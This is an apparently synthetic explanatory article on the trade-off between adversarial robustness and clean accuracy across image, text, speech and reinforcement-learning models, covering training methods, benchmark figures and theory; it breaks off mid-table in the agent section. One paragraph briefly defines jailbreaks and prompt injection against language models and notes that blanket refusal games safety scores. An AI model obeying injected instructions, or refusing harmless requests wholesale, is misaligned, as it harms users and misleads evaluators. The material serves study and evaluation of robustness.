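# Does adversarial robustness cost accuracy in language, speech and reinforcement learning?

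## What the trade-off is and how each field measures it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised the picture now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. Since about 2017 researchers have known how to train image classifiers to be considerably robust, but these classifiers usually do worse on unaltered pictures, a loss called the robustness–accuracy trade-off. It is less clear whether the same trade-off occurs in text models, speech recognisers and agents trained by reinforcement learning, partly because "slightly altered" and "worse" mean different things in each field.

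### Two objectives

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the expected loss small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, D is the distribution that examples come from, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Robust training needs one more ingredient, the perturbation set Δ, which contains every change the attacker may make. The goal is then a small expected worst-case loss:

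$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the two in this form. For images, Δ is usually the set of all changes no larger than a budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel value separately. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

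Clean performance is how well a model does on unaltered inputs. Robust performance is the same measure when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. The size of the trade-off is the difference in clean performance between a model trained to minimize expected loss and one trained to minimize worst-case loss. A model's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, whether or not there is a trade-off, because the attacker may also leave an input unchanged.

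The standard way to pursue the worst-case objective is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. The inner part attacks the current model by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point inside the allowed set, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the set if it has strayed out, and repeats:

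$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The outer part then updates the parameters on the altered image as it would on an ordinary training example. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but they trusted it because, over 100,000 random starts for each of several images, the attack kept ending at nearly the same loss. A stricter alternative, certified training, minimises a provable upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set.

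### The cost in image classifiers

In their founding paper, Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy under the hardest attack they tried was 89.3%.

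Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the budget for adversarial training grew. It was 92.20% with standard training, 89.64% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 41.93%. Training on half natural and half altered images at that budget gave higher clean accuracy (84.72%) but lower accuracy under PGD (37.56%). With few training images, adversarial training instead raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the advantage shrank and then reversed as the training set grew.

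The gap has since narrowed but remains large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with that of standard models. ImageNet, the hardest of the datasets, has a thousand classes of photographs. The robust accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Best standard model, clean | Most robust model, clean / robust | Mean clean gap to a standard model of matched architecture |
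|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% / 75.28% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% / 87.28% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% / 44.78% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% / 62.12% | −8.52 points |

The best robust models therefore trail the best standard ones by roughly 4 to 21 points. That comparison mixes the effect of robust training with differences in architecture. The last column addresses this by matching architectures, but for 94 of the 184 matched models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. The newest robust models in the set date from 2024. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best of the four strong robust classifiers they used, a Swin-L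 transformer, had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images.

The choice of baseline can hide most of the accuracy gap. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, as of April 2026, the robust model at the top has 93.68% clean accuracy and the standard model at the bottom has 94.78%, a difference of about one point. But the standard model is a smaller network, and the robust one trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The robust model is almost six points less accurate than the best standard model in Bunzel's comparison.

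### Text, speech and agents

None of this carries over directly to text, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts while words are discrete. Changing one word can also reverse the right answer, as in "the film was good" and "the film was bad", which a sentiment classifier should label differently. Researchers therefore have to specify which replacements preserve meaning, for instance by giving each word a list of synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five permitted substitutes per word has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, and an attacker has to search them without a gradient to follow. Some methods avoid this search by using gradients to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, but a perturbed vector may not correspond to any real text.

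Attacks on conversational language models include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker plants in a web page or email the model will read. The attacker can often write any text, rather than being limited to small changes to an original input. A model can get a perfect safety score on tests of these attacks by refusing every request, so researchers can detect the loss of usefulness only by also testing it on harmless requests.

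Audio is closer to images, since a waveform is a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. But a speech recogniser outputs a sequence of words, and an early error can disturb later ones. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore maximises a loss over the full transcript. It also ties the budget to the loudness of the recording by requiring a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels. In its formula, this caps the change to any audio sample at about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude, so an attacker can change a loud recording more than a quiet one.

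In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Suppose an attacker shifts the lane markings in a driving agent's camera image, and the agent steers left. Even if the attacker does nothing more, the next frame shows the car off-centre. The attack that does the most damage over an episode may therefore differ from the one that causes the biggest error at each moment. Theorists call the case where the attacker alters only the agent's observations a state-adversarial decision process.

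The measures differ accordingly.

| Field | Typical perturbation set | Clean performance | Robust performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Pixel changes up to ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| Text classification | Synonym swaps | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| Language-model assistants and agents | Jailbreak prompts, injected instructions | Benign utility; over-refusal | Attack success rate; tasks completed under attack |
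| Speech recognition | Audio noise below a set loudness | Word error rate | Word error rate under attack |
| Reinforcement learning | Small changes to observations | Natural return | Return under attack |

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that a language-model agent completes when nobody attacks it, and over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. If a classifier gets 90% of clean inputs right and an attacker flips a fifth of those, the attack success rate is 20% and the robust accuracy is 72%, so the two don't necessarily add up to 100%. Return is the total reward from an episode, often with later rewards discounted, and natural return is the return without an attacker. Each task has its own reward scale, so a loss of 100 can be negligible in one task and severe in another.

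Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the correct transcript is "please turn the kitchen lights off", which has six words, and the recogniser returns "turn the chicken lights off now". It has deleted "please", replaced "kitchen" with "chicken" and inserted "now", so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 50%. A lower rate is better, so if making a recogniser robust reduces its accuracy, the rate rises. The rate can exceed 100%. If the recogniser returned ten wrong words in place of those six, it would make six substitutions and four insertions, for a rate of 10/6, or 167%.

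### Three different claims about cost

"Robustness costs accuracy" can mean that a particular trained model lost clean performance. One fair comparison is enough to establish this, provided the robust and standard models have the same architecture, data and tuning effort. The CIFAR-10 drop from 92.20% to 79.57% is evidence of this kind for that network, budget and training method.

The sentence can also mean that every available method loses clean performance. Testing that claim requires a survey of methods, and a single sound counterexample refutes it. Bunzel comes close to such a survey for images and finds two robust models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. Neither is a very convincing exception. The CIFAR-10 model is compared with a baseline from a related architecture. For the ImageNet model, Bunzel used torchvision baselines from the original training recipes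 and left out improved ones, so better training in general could explain so small a lead. Claims to have "harmonised" accuracy and robustness need the same scrutiny. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but over other adversarially trained models. A method can beat all of those and still have lower clean accuracy than a standard network.

The strongest version of the claim is that no model could avoid the loss of accuracy, regardless of how it was trained or how much data it had. Experiments cannot establish this. It requires a proof about the data distribution and the perturbation set, and Tsipras and colleagues gave one for an artificial distribution they designed. The perturbation set matters as much as the data. If it includes changes that alter the right answer, such as replacing "good" with "bad", a loss is unavoidable for a reason that has little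 to do with how networks learn.

### Why a weak attack makes robustness look free

Researchers usually can't compute the worst case exactly, so they run an attack and count the inputs the model still handles correctly. Because an attack can miss damaging changes, this method can overstate a model's robustness but never understate it. This bias is particularly misleading when measuring the trade-off, because a defence that does almost nothing tends to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, and a weak attack makes it appear to add robustness without reducing accuracy.

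The same network can have very different accuracy under different attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 86.0% under a transfer attack, which they computed on a normally trained copy of the network and then reused, and 45.8% under a white-box attack with the network's own gradients. The gap is larger in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which includes robustness tests of defences meant for privacy. On a face-recognition dataset, a defence called MID had 95.0% clean accuracy, against 95.8% for the undefended network. MID kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack, a method that uses no gradients, but 0% under the full AutoAttack battery, which counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The undefended network scored 0.2% under Square Attack, so that test alone would have suggested a large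 gain in robustness with a loss of less than one point of clean accuracy.

Such overestimates were common in published papers. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran AutoAttack on existing defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one of 49 cases. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 in 8. The bottom of the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench still lists several defences that had appeared to add robustness with little loss of accuracy, including one with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

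AutoAttack can also be too weak. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, sometimes lowers measured robust accuracy further. RobustBench lists a model whose robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once the evaluators added attacks transferred from the network it was based on. A certified figure can't overstate robustness, because it is a proven lower bound, but the models that allow certification have tended to lose a lot of accuracy. One verifiably robust network on the same list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, close to the 32.64% measured with AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

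## Why accuracy might fall: theory for classifiers

Theorists have proposed at least five explanations for why classifiers lose clean accuracy in robust training. The most predictive features may be easy for an attacker to reverse. The training set may be too small. The perturbation set may contain changes that alter the right answer. Networks and training algorithms may fall short of what is possible. Training may also force a network to handle inputs that never occur naturally. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they have different implications for whether more data would remove the loss and which perturbations should cause it.

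### Features that predict well but are easy to reverse

A classifier can become very accurate by adding up many weak clues. Tsipras and colleagues built their proof on an artificial distribution in which an attacker can reverse all the weak clues at once. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₁, which usually equals the label, and d weak features, each of which leans very slightly towards it:

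$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, while its mean is still 0.03 in the direction of the label. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, away from the label. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average therefore has about 99.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

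If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is either −1 or +1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and the classifier that relies on it still has 95% accuracy.

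The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy.

The proof needs only two quantities. Let B be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the weak features come from the opposite class's distribution. Let A be the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. On clean inputs the weak features always come from the true class, so they conflict with the strong feature only when the strong feature is wrong. The clean error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B. Under the attack the weak features always come from the wrong class, so the conflict arises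 whenever the strong feature is right, and the accuracy is (1 − p)A + pB. Since p is at least one half,

$$(1-p)A+pB\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[\,pA+(1-p)B\,\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When features conflict, following the strong feature gives the wrong answer on 5% of clean inputs but the right answer on 95% of attacked inputs. The factor of 19 is 95% divided by 5%.

The argument doesn't depend on sample size, so the loss of accuracy remains even with unlimited data. The training algorithm doesn't cause the loss either. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on a version of the problem with slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). With ordinary training, its accuracy is more than 99% on clean data and less than 1% under attack. With adversarial training, the classifier puts no weight on the weak features,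 so its accuracy is exactly p in both cases.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the networks used in language models, which infers how to classify from labelled examples in its input. It also finds that, as the data grow without limit, adversarial training leaves a fixed amount of extra clean error, except in one special case where it leaves none.

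These theorems show only that such distributions exist, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, restates the Tsipras result this way. Whether photographs resemble the artificial distribution is an empirical question. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues attributed the trade-off to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but can be reversed by an allowed perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training dropped every pixel below a certain correlation.

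The argument also depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier that used only that feature would make no errors, with or without an attacker. People seem to recognise objects in slightly altered photographs easily, which suggests that a nearly perfect robust feature exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle patterns that people ignore.

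### Too little data

Even if an accurate robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning one that is merely accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of points in d dimensions, scattered around opposite centres θ and −θ, each at distance √d from the origin. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. To reach 1% error under ℓ∞ attacks of a small constant size ε, a learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

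The reason is easiest to see with a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results. A classifier that learns from one example uses that example as its weights, which are therefore mostly noise. On a clean input, the errors in the weights largely cancel out. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can choose the direction of each change so that the errors add up, which shifts the classifier's output by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

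Suppose that d = 10,000, θ is +1 or −1 in every coordinate, and σ = 5. With weights from one example, the score of a new input averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But the absolute weights sum to about 41,000, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,000, which reduces accuracy to about 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy is above 99.9%.

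Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can avoid the need for more examples. In their proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the n training examples, then subtracts it from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. A learner that has seen only those examples can then no longer tell the two classes apart. When n is small, the estimate is close to zero in every coordinate, so the shift stays within the attacker's budget.

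How much extra data robustness requires depends on the type of input. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is −1 or +1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two undoes any attack smaller than 1, and one example again suffices for both clean and robust accuracy. A linear classifier without the rounding step still needs many more. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that robustness is so easy to achieve on MNIST for the same reason, since its pixels are nearly all black or white. In their experiments, a rounding layer helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

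None of this yet explains why adversarial training would lower clean accuracy. A shortage of data lowers robust accuracy, but in the model with scattered points, averaging enough examples produces one classifier that does well on both clean and attacked inputs.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding altered training examples can make a model less accurate, even when every added example has the correct answer. The paper studies linear regression without noise, where the true rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. There are fewer examples than unknowns, so many rules fit the data, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights. Adding correct examples changes which rule that is, and the new one can be further from the true rule.

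Their smallest case has three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, θ₃), and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its training data. If the only training input is (0, 0, 1), the data determine only the third weight, so the learner sets the first two to zero and gets (0, 0, θ₃). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and they are smallest when split equally, so the learner gets (½, ½, θ₃). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right by luck, is now wrong. If the second coordinate varies much more than the first in real inputs, the overall error increases. With variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

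In general, with Σ for the covariance of the inputs, the change in clean error is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

Here v is the part of the true weights that the added examples reveal, and w is the part that remains undetermined. The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative, but the second can be negative because a learner that favours small weights fits the new information partly by changing its weights in directions the data do not determine. In the example the two terms are 2.75 and −4.5. When the data determine every weight, w is zero and the added examples can do no harm.

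Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that unlabelled inputs can prevent this loss of accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels many new inputs, and the robust model learns to match those labels while keeping its output constant under the allowed changes. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's and equals its own robust error.

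On this account, the drop in accuracy should disappear as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrank on CIFAR-10. In the image experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the drop appeared as the training set grew. A theoretical result by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, may reconcile these findings. It shows that when perturbations are small, the drop in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the main difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

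### Perturbations that change the right answer

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the perturbation set includes changes that alter the right answer, such as replacing "good" with "bad". The size of the loss depends on how many inputs these changes affect. If a fifth of all inputs have a neighbour in the perturbation set with a different right answer, a classifier with perfect clean accuracy has at most 80% robust accuracy, however much data it has and however well it is trained. Min and colleagues obtained the same result for large perturbations in their own model.

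The Tsipras distribution may itself be an example. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that its attacker can change the true label. The numbers from the worked example support this objection. After the attack, the strong feature favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the 10,000 shifted weak features typically favour the opposite label by about e¹⁸ to 1. An ideal observer who saw only the altered input would therefore pick the opposite label, with odds of more than 3 million to one. The observer would be wrong if the label records what the camera was pointing at, but right if it means the most probable class given the input, because the attack would then have changed the correct answer. With images, researchers try to avoid this problem by choosing attack budgets small enough that people don't notice the changes.

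A milder version of the problem arises when the right answer stays the same but the proper degree of confidence changes. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the trade-off to the loss used in adversarial training. Written in terms of probabilities, that loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

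Here B(x) contains the allowed versions of x, p_d gives the true label probabilities, p_θ gives the model's, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a permitted alteration of it has a 70% chance. This loss penalises a model that correctly gives 90% and 70%, because the target for the altered photograph is still 90%. Training therefore pushes the model's predictions to vary too little across versions of the same input. Pang and colleagues replace the target with p_d(y|x′), the true probabilities at the altered input. The true distribution then minimises both the robust loss and the ordinary loss.

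They also show when ordinary adversarial training goes too far. If a true distance D replaces KL, the original loss R and the corrected loss S satisfy

$$|R-C|\;\le\;S\;\le\;R+C,\qquad C=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_d(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The constant C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation set. While R is well above C, lowering R also lowers the upper bound on S. Once R is below C, lowering it further raises the minimum possible value of S, so the model's predictions have to move away from the true probabilities.

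The new definition does not change how anyone measures accuracy. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label is the same throughout the perturbation set, and under that assumption a model with the true probabilities has the best possible clean and robust accuracy. The assumption fails in the Tsipras distribution. Pang and colleagues found a flaw in the training loss, but fixing it recovers only a little accuracy. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean loss against stability. Replacing KL with squared error raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.4%. With plain adversarial training, clean accuracy did not rise. Ordinary networks exceed 92% clean accuracy on this dataset. Pang and colleagues accept that limited data would still cause a trade-off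 under their definition.

### Models and training methods that fall short

The remaining loss of accuracy might come from the training methods. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accurate, robust image classifiers exist but that current methods fail to find them. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Assigning each input to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r, because an input moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than 2r − r = r from every other.

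They then measured the following ℓ∞ distances in real image collections, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance exceeds 2ε, so by this measure the usual attacks are too small to move an image from one class to another.

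This does not prove that an accurate robust classifier exists for all the images the datasets represent. Yang and colleagues measured finite samples, and they acknowledge that the full classes could lie closer together, though they expect such close pairs to be too rare to matter on a test set. But a sample can look well separated even when no accurate robust classifier exists. Among 10,000 draws from the Tsipras distribution in the worked example, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. With so many noisy features, two draws almost always differ greatly in at least one. The draws would easily pass the separation test, although the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues correctly reply that the Tsipras distribution is not separated, since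 its normal curves extend without limit, but measuring a sample would not reveal this.

The argument also doesn't show how to learn such a classifier. Assigning an input to the nearest class requires knowing every member of every class, and using the nearest training image is a different and weaker rule. Separation doesn't limit how many examples or how much computation learning requires. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a classifier that is both accurate and robust takes far more computation than finding one that only has to be accurate.

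Limited capacity is another possible explanation, since a model may be too simple to represent a boundary that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute an explanation of this kind to Nakkiran, but doubt that it fits deep networks, which are flexible enough to memorise random labels. The training results of Yang and colleagues support that doubt. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and about 93.5% under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network had enough capacity for its training images, and the optimiser found a good solution for them. The lower accuracy on new images suggests a shortage of data more than a shortage of capacity, although a rule that works for all images could still need a larger network.

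*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers two-class problems with no restriction on the form of the classifier. It compares the robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on clean inputs. If ε is the attacker's budget, the distance between the two is at most of order √ε, or of order ε when the Bayes classifier is regular enough. The robust boundary must therefore approach the most accurate one as the budget shrinks. But the bound does not directly limit the share of inputs that end up on the wrong side, and an order of growth does not determine the size of the loss at a given budget. In the Tsipras example, a change of only 0.06 in each of 10,000 features amounts to a Euclidean distance of 6, the full distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features.

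Certified training may also reduce accuracy because the bound it minimises can be much higher than the true worst-case loss. One way to compute this bound is to track the range of values each unit in the network could take. Suppose an input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the network subtracts it from itself. The result is always zero, but a method that tracks the two copies separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Small overestimates like this can accumulate across layers. Training then penalises the network for failures that no attacker could cause, and the network may lose useful features as a result.

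### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Most grids of random pixels look like static. Natural images are thought to occupy a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible grids. Changing the slant or thickness of a letter, for example, moves its image along this surface. Stutz and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples also lie on it.

For one test they generated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by rotating, scaling and shifting them, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They computed adversarial examples with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and then searched for the nearest point on the manifold. This was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Results were similar on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, though they had to approximate the manifold there from each image's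 50 nearest neighbours.

They also constructed attacks that stay on the manifold. An encoder turns an image into a short code z, and a decoder, dec, turns codes back into images. The attacker searches for a small change ζ to the code:

$$\max_{\zeta}\;L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

On-manifold perturbations produce images that look like natural variants, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. Stutz and colleagues count such an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label is still its most probable label under the true distribution. A mistake on it is an ordinary generalisation error, because the image could have appeared in the test set. They conclude that training with on-manifold perturbations should improve clean accuracy, and that robustness to ordinary adversarial examples need not conflict with clean accuracy.

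This explains why some perturbations might improve accuracy better than it explains why others reduce it. If off-manifold inputs never occur, a classifier could be robust to them without changing any of its answers on natural images, provided that different classes are more than 2ε apart. For off-manifold training to lower clean accuracy, something else has to connect the two, such as a training set too small to determine the classifier's behaviour on the manifold, or a network that can't handle both kinds of input. Stutz and colleagues say that accurate robust models are possible but require more examples. The explanation also requires a manifold with zero probability outside it, which the Tsipras distribution lacks because its noise gives every combination of weak-feature values some probability.

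### What each cause predicts

The proofs above concern classifiers or simple regression, and the accompanying experiments mostly use images. Applying the proofs to speech and reinforcement learning is an extrapolation. For reinforcement learning agents, this extrapolation covers only the response to a single observation.

For text, Raghunathan and colleagues list synonym replacement among the changes that preserve the right answer, and a good replacement usually yields another natural sentence, unlike a small change to word vectors. If accuracy falls because perturbed inputs leave the manifold, training on perturbed word vectors should reduce it more than training on synonyms. If accuracy falls because perturbations change the right answer, synonym training should reduce it more, since a careless synonym can change the meaning, whereas a very small change to a vector probably doesn't. Schmidt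 and colleagues' rounding argument also suggests that a model could easily resist small vector changes by replacing each perturbed vector with that of the nearest real word.

| Proposed cause | Text | Speech | Control | Larger datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting features | Cost if permitted substitutions erase useful cues in word choice | Cost if recognisers use acoustic cues fainter than the allowed noise | Cost if good decisions depend on details smaller than the budget | Cost remains |
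| Too little data | Highest cost on tasks with few labelled examples | Highest cost with few hours of transcribed audio | Low cost where a simulator supplies ample experience | Cost eventually disappears |
| Changed answers | Cost grows as synonym lists become looser | Little cost until noise hides words from human listeners | Cost if situations that need different actions look alike within the budget | Cost remains |
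| Weak optimisation, small models or loose bounds | Cost varies with the method; highest for loose certified bounds | Same, and bounds may loosen over long recordings | Same, and unstable training may add to it | Cost remains until models or methods improve |
| Off-manifold perturbations | Natural rewordings help; perturbed word vectors may hurt | Realistic noise and accents help; artificial noise may hurt | Physically possible observations help; arbitrary sensor changes may hurt | Cost shrinks, as does the benefit of on-manifold training |

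## Why return might fall: theory for agents

The explanations for classifiers deal with one answer at a time, so theorists need a different model for agents, whose mistakes carry over into later decisions. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in state s is the expected return from there:

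$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When there is no attacker, a single policy can achieve the highest value in every state without using randomness or memory.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added an attacker who changes what the agent observes but not the true state. In state s, the attacker picks a false observation ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). The agent chooses its action as if it were in ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy and always gives the same false observation in the same state.

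For a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary decision problem. The attacker is itself an agent, whose actions are false observations and whose reward is the victim's loss. The victim's value under the worst attack satisfies

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\big]$$

It is much harder to find the best policy against such an attacker, and sometimes there isn't one.

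### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues show this with three states arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is therefore to move from S₁ to S₂ and stay there, which earns 1 at every step.

Now the attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time. In S₁ the attacker shows S₂, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In S₂ and S₃ the attacker shows S₁, so the agent moves and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, four policies have the following values.

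| Policy | Values in S₁, S₂, S₃ without an attacker | Values under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal policy | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
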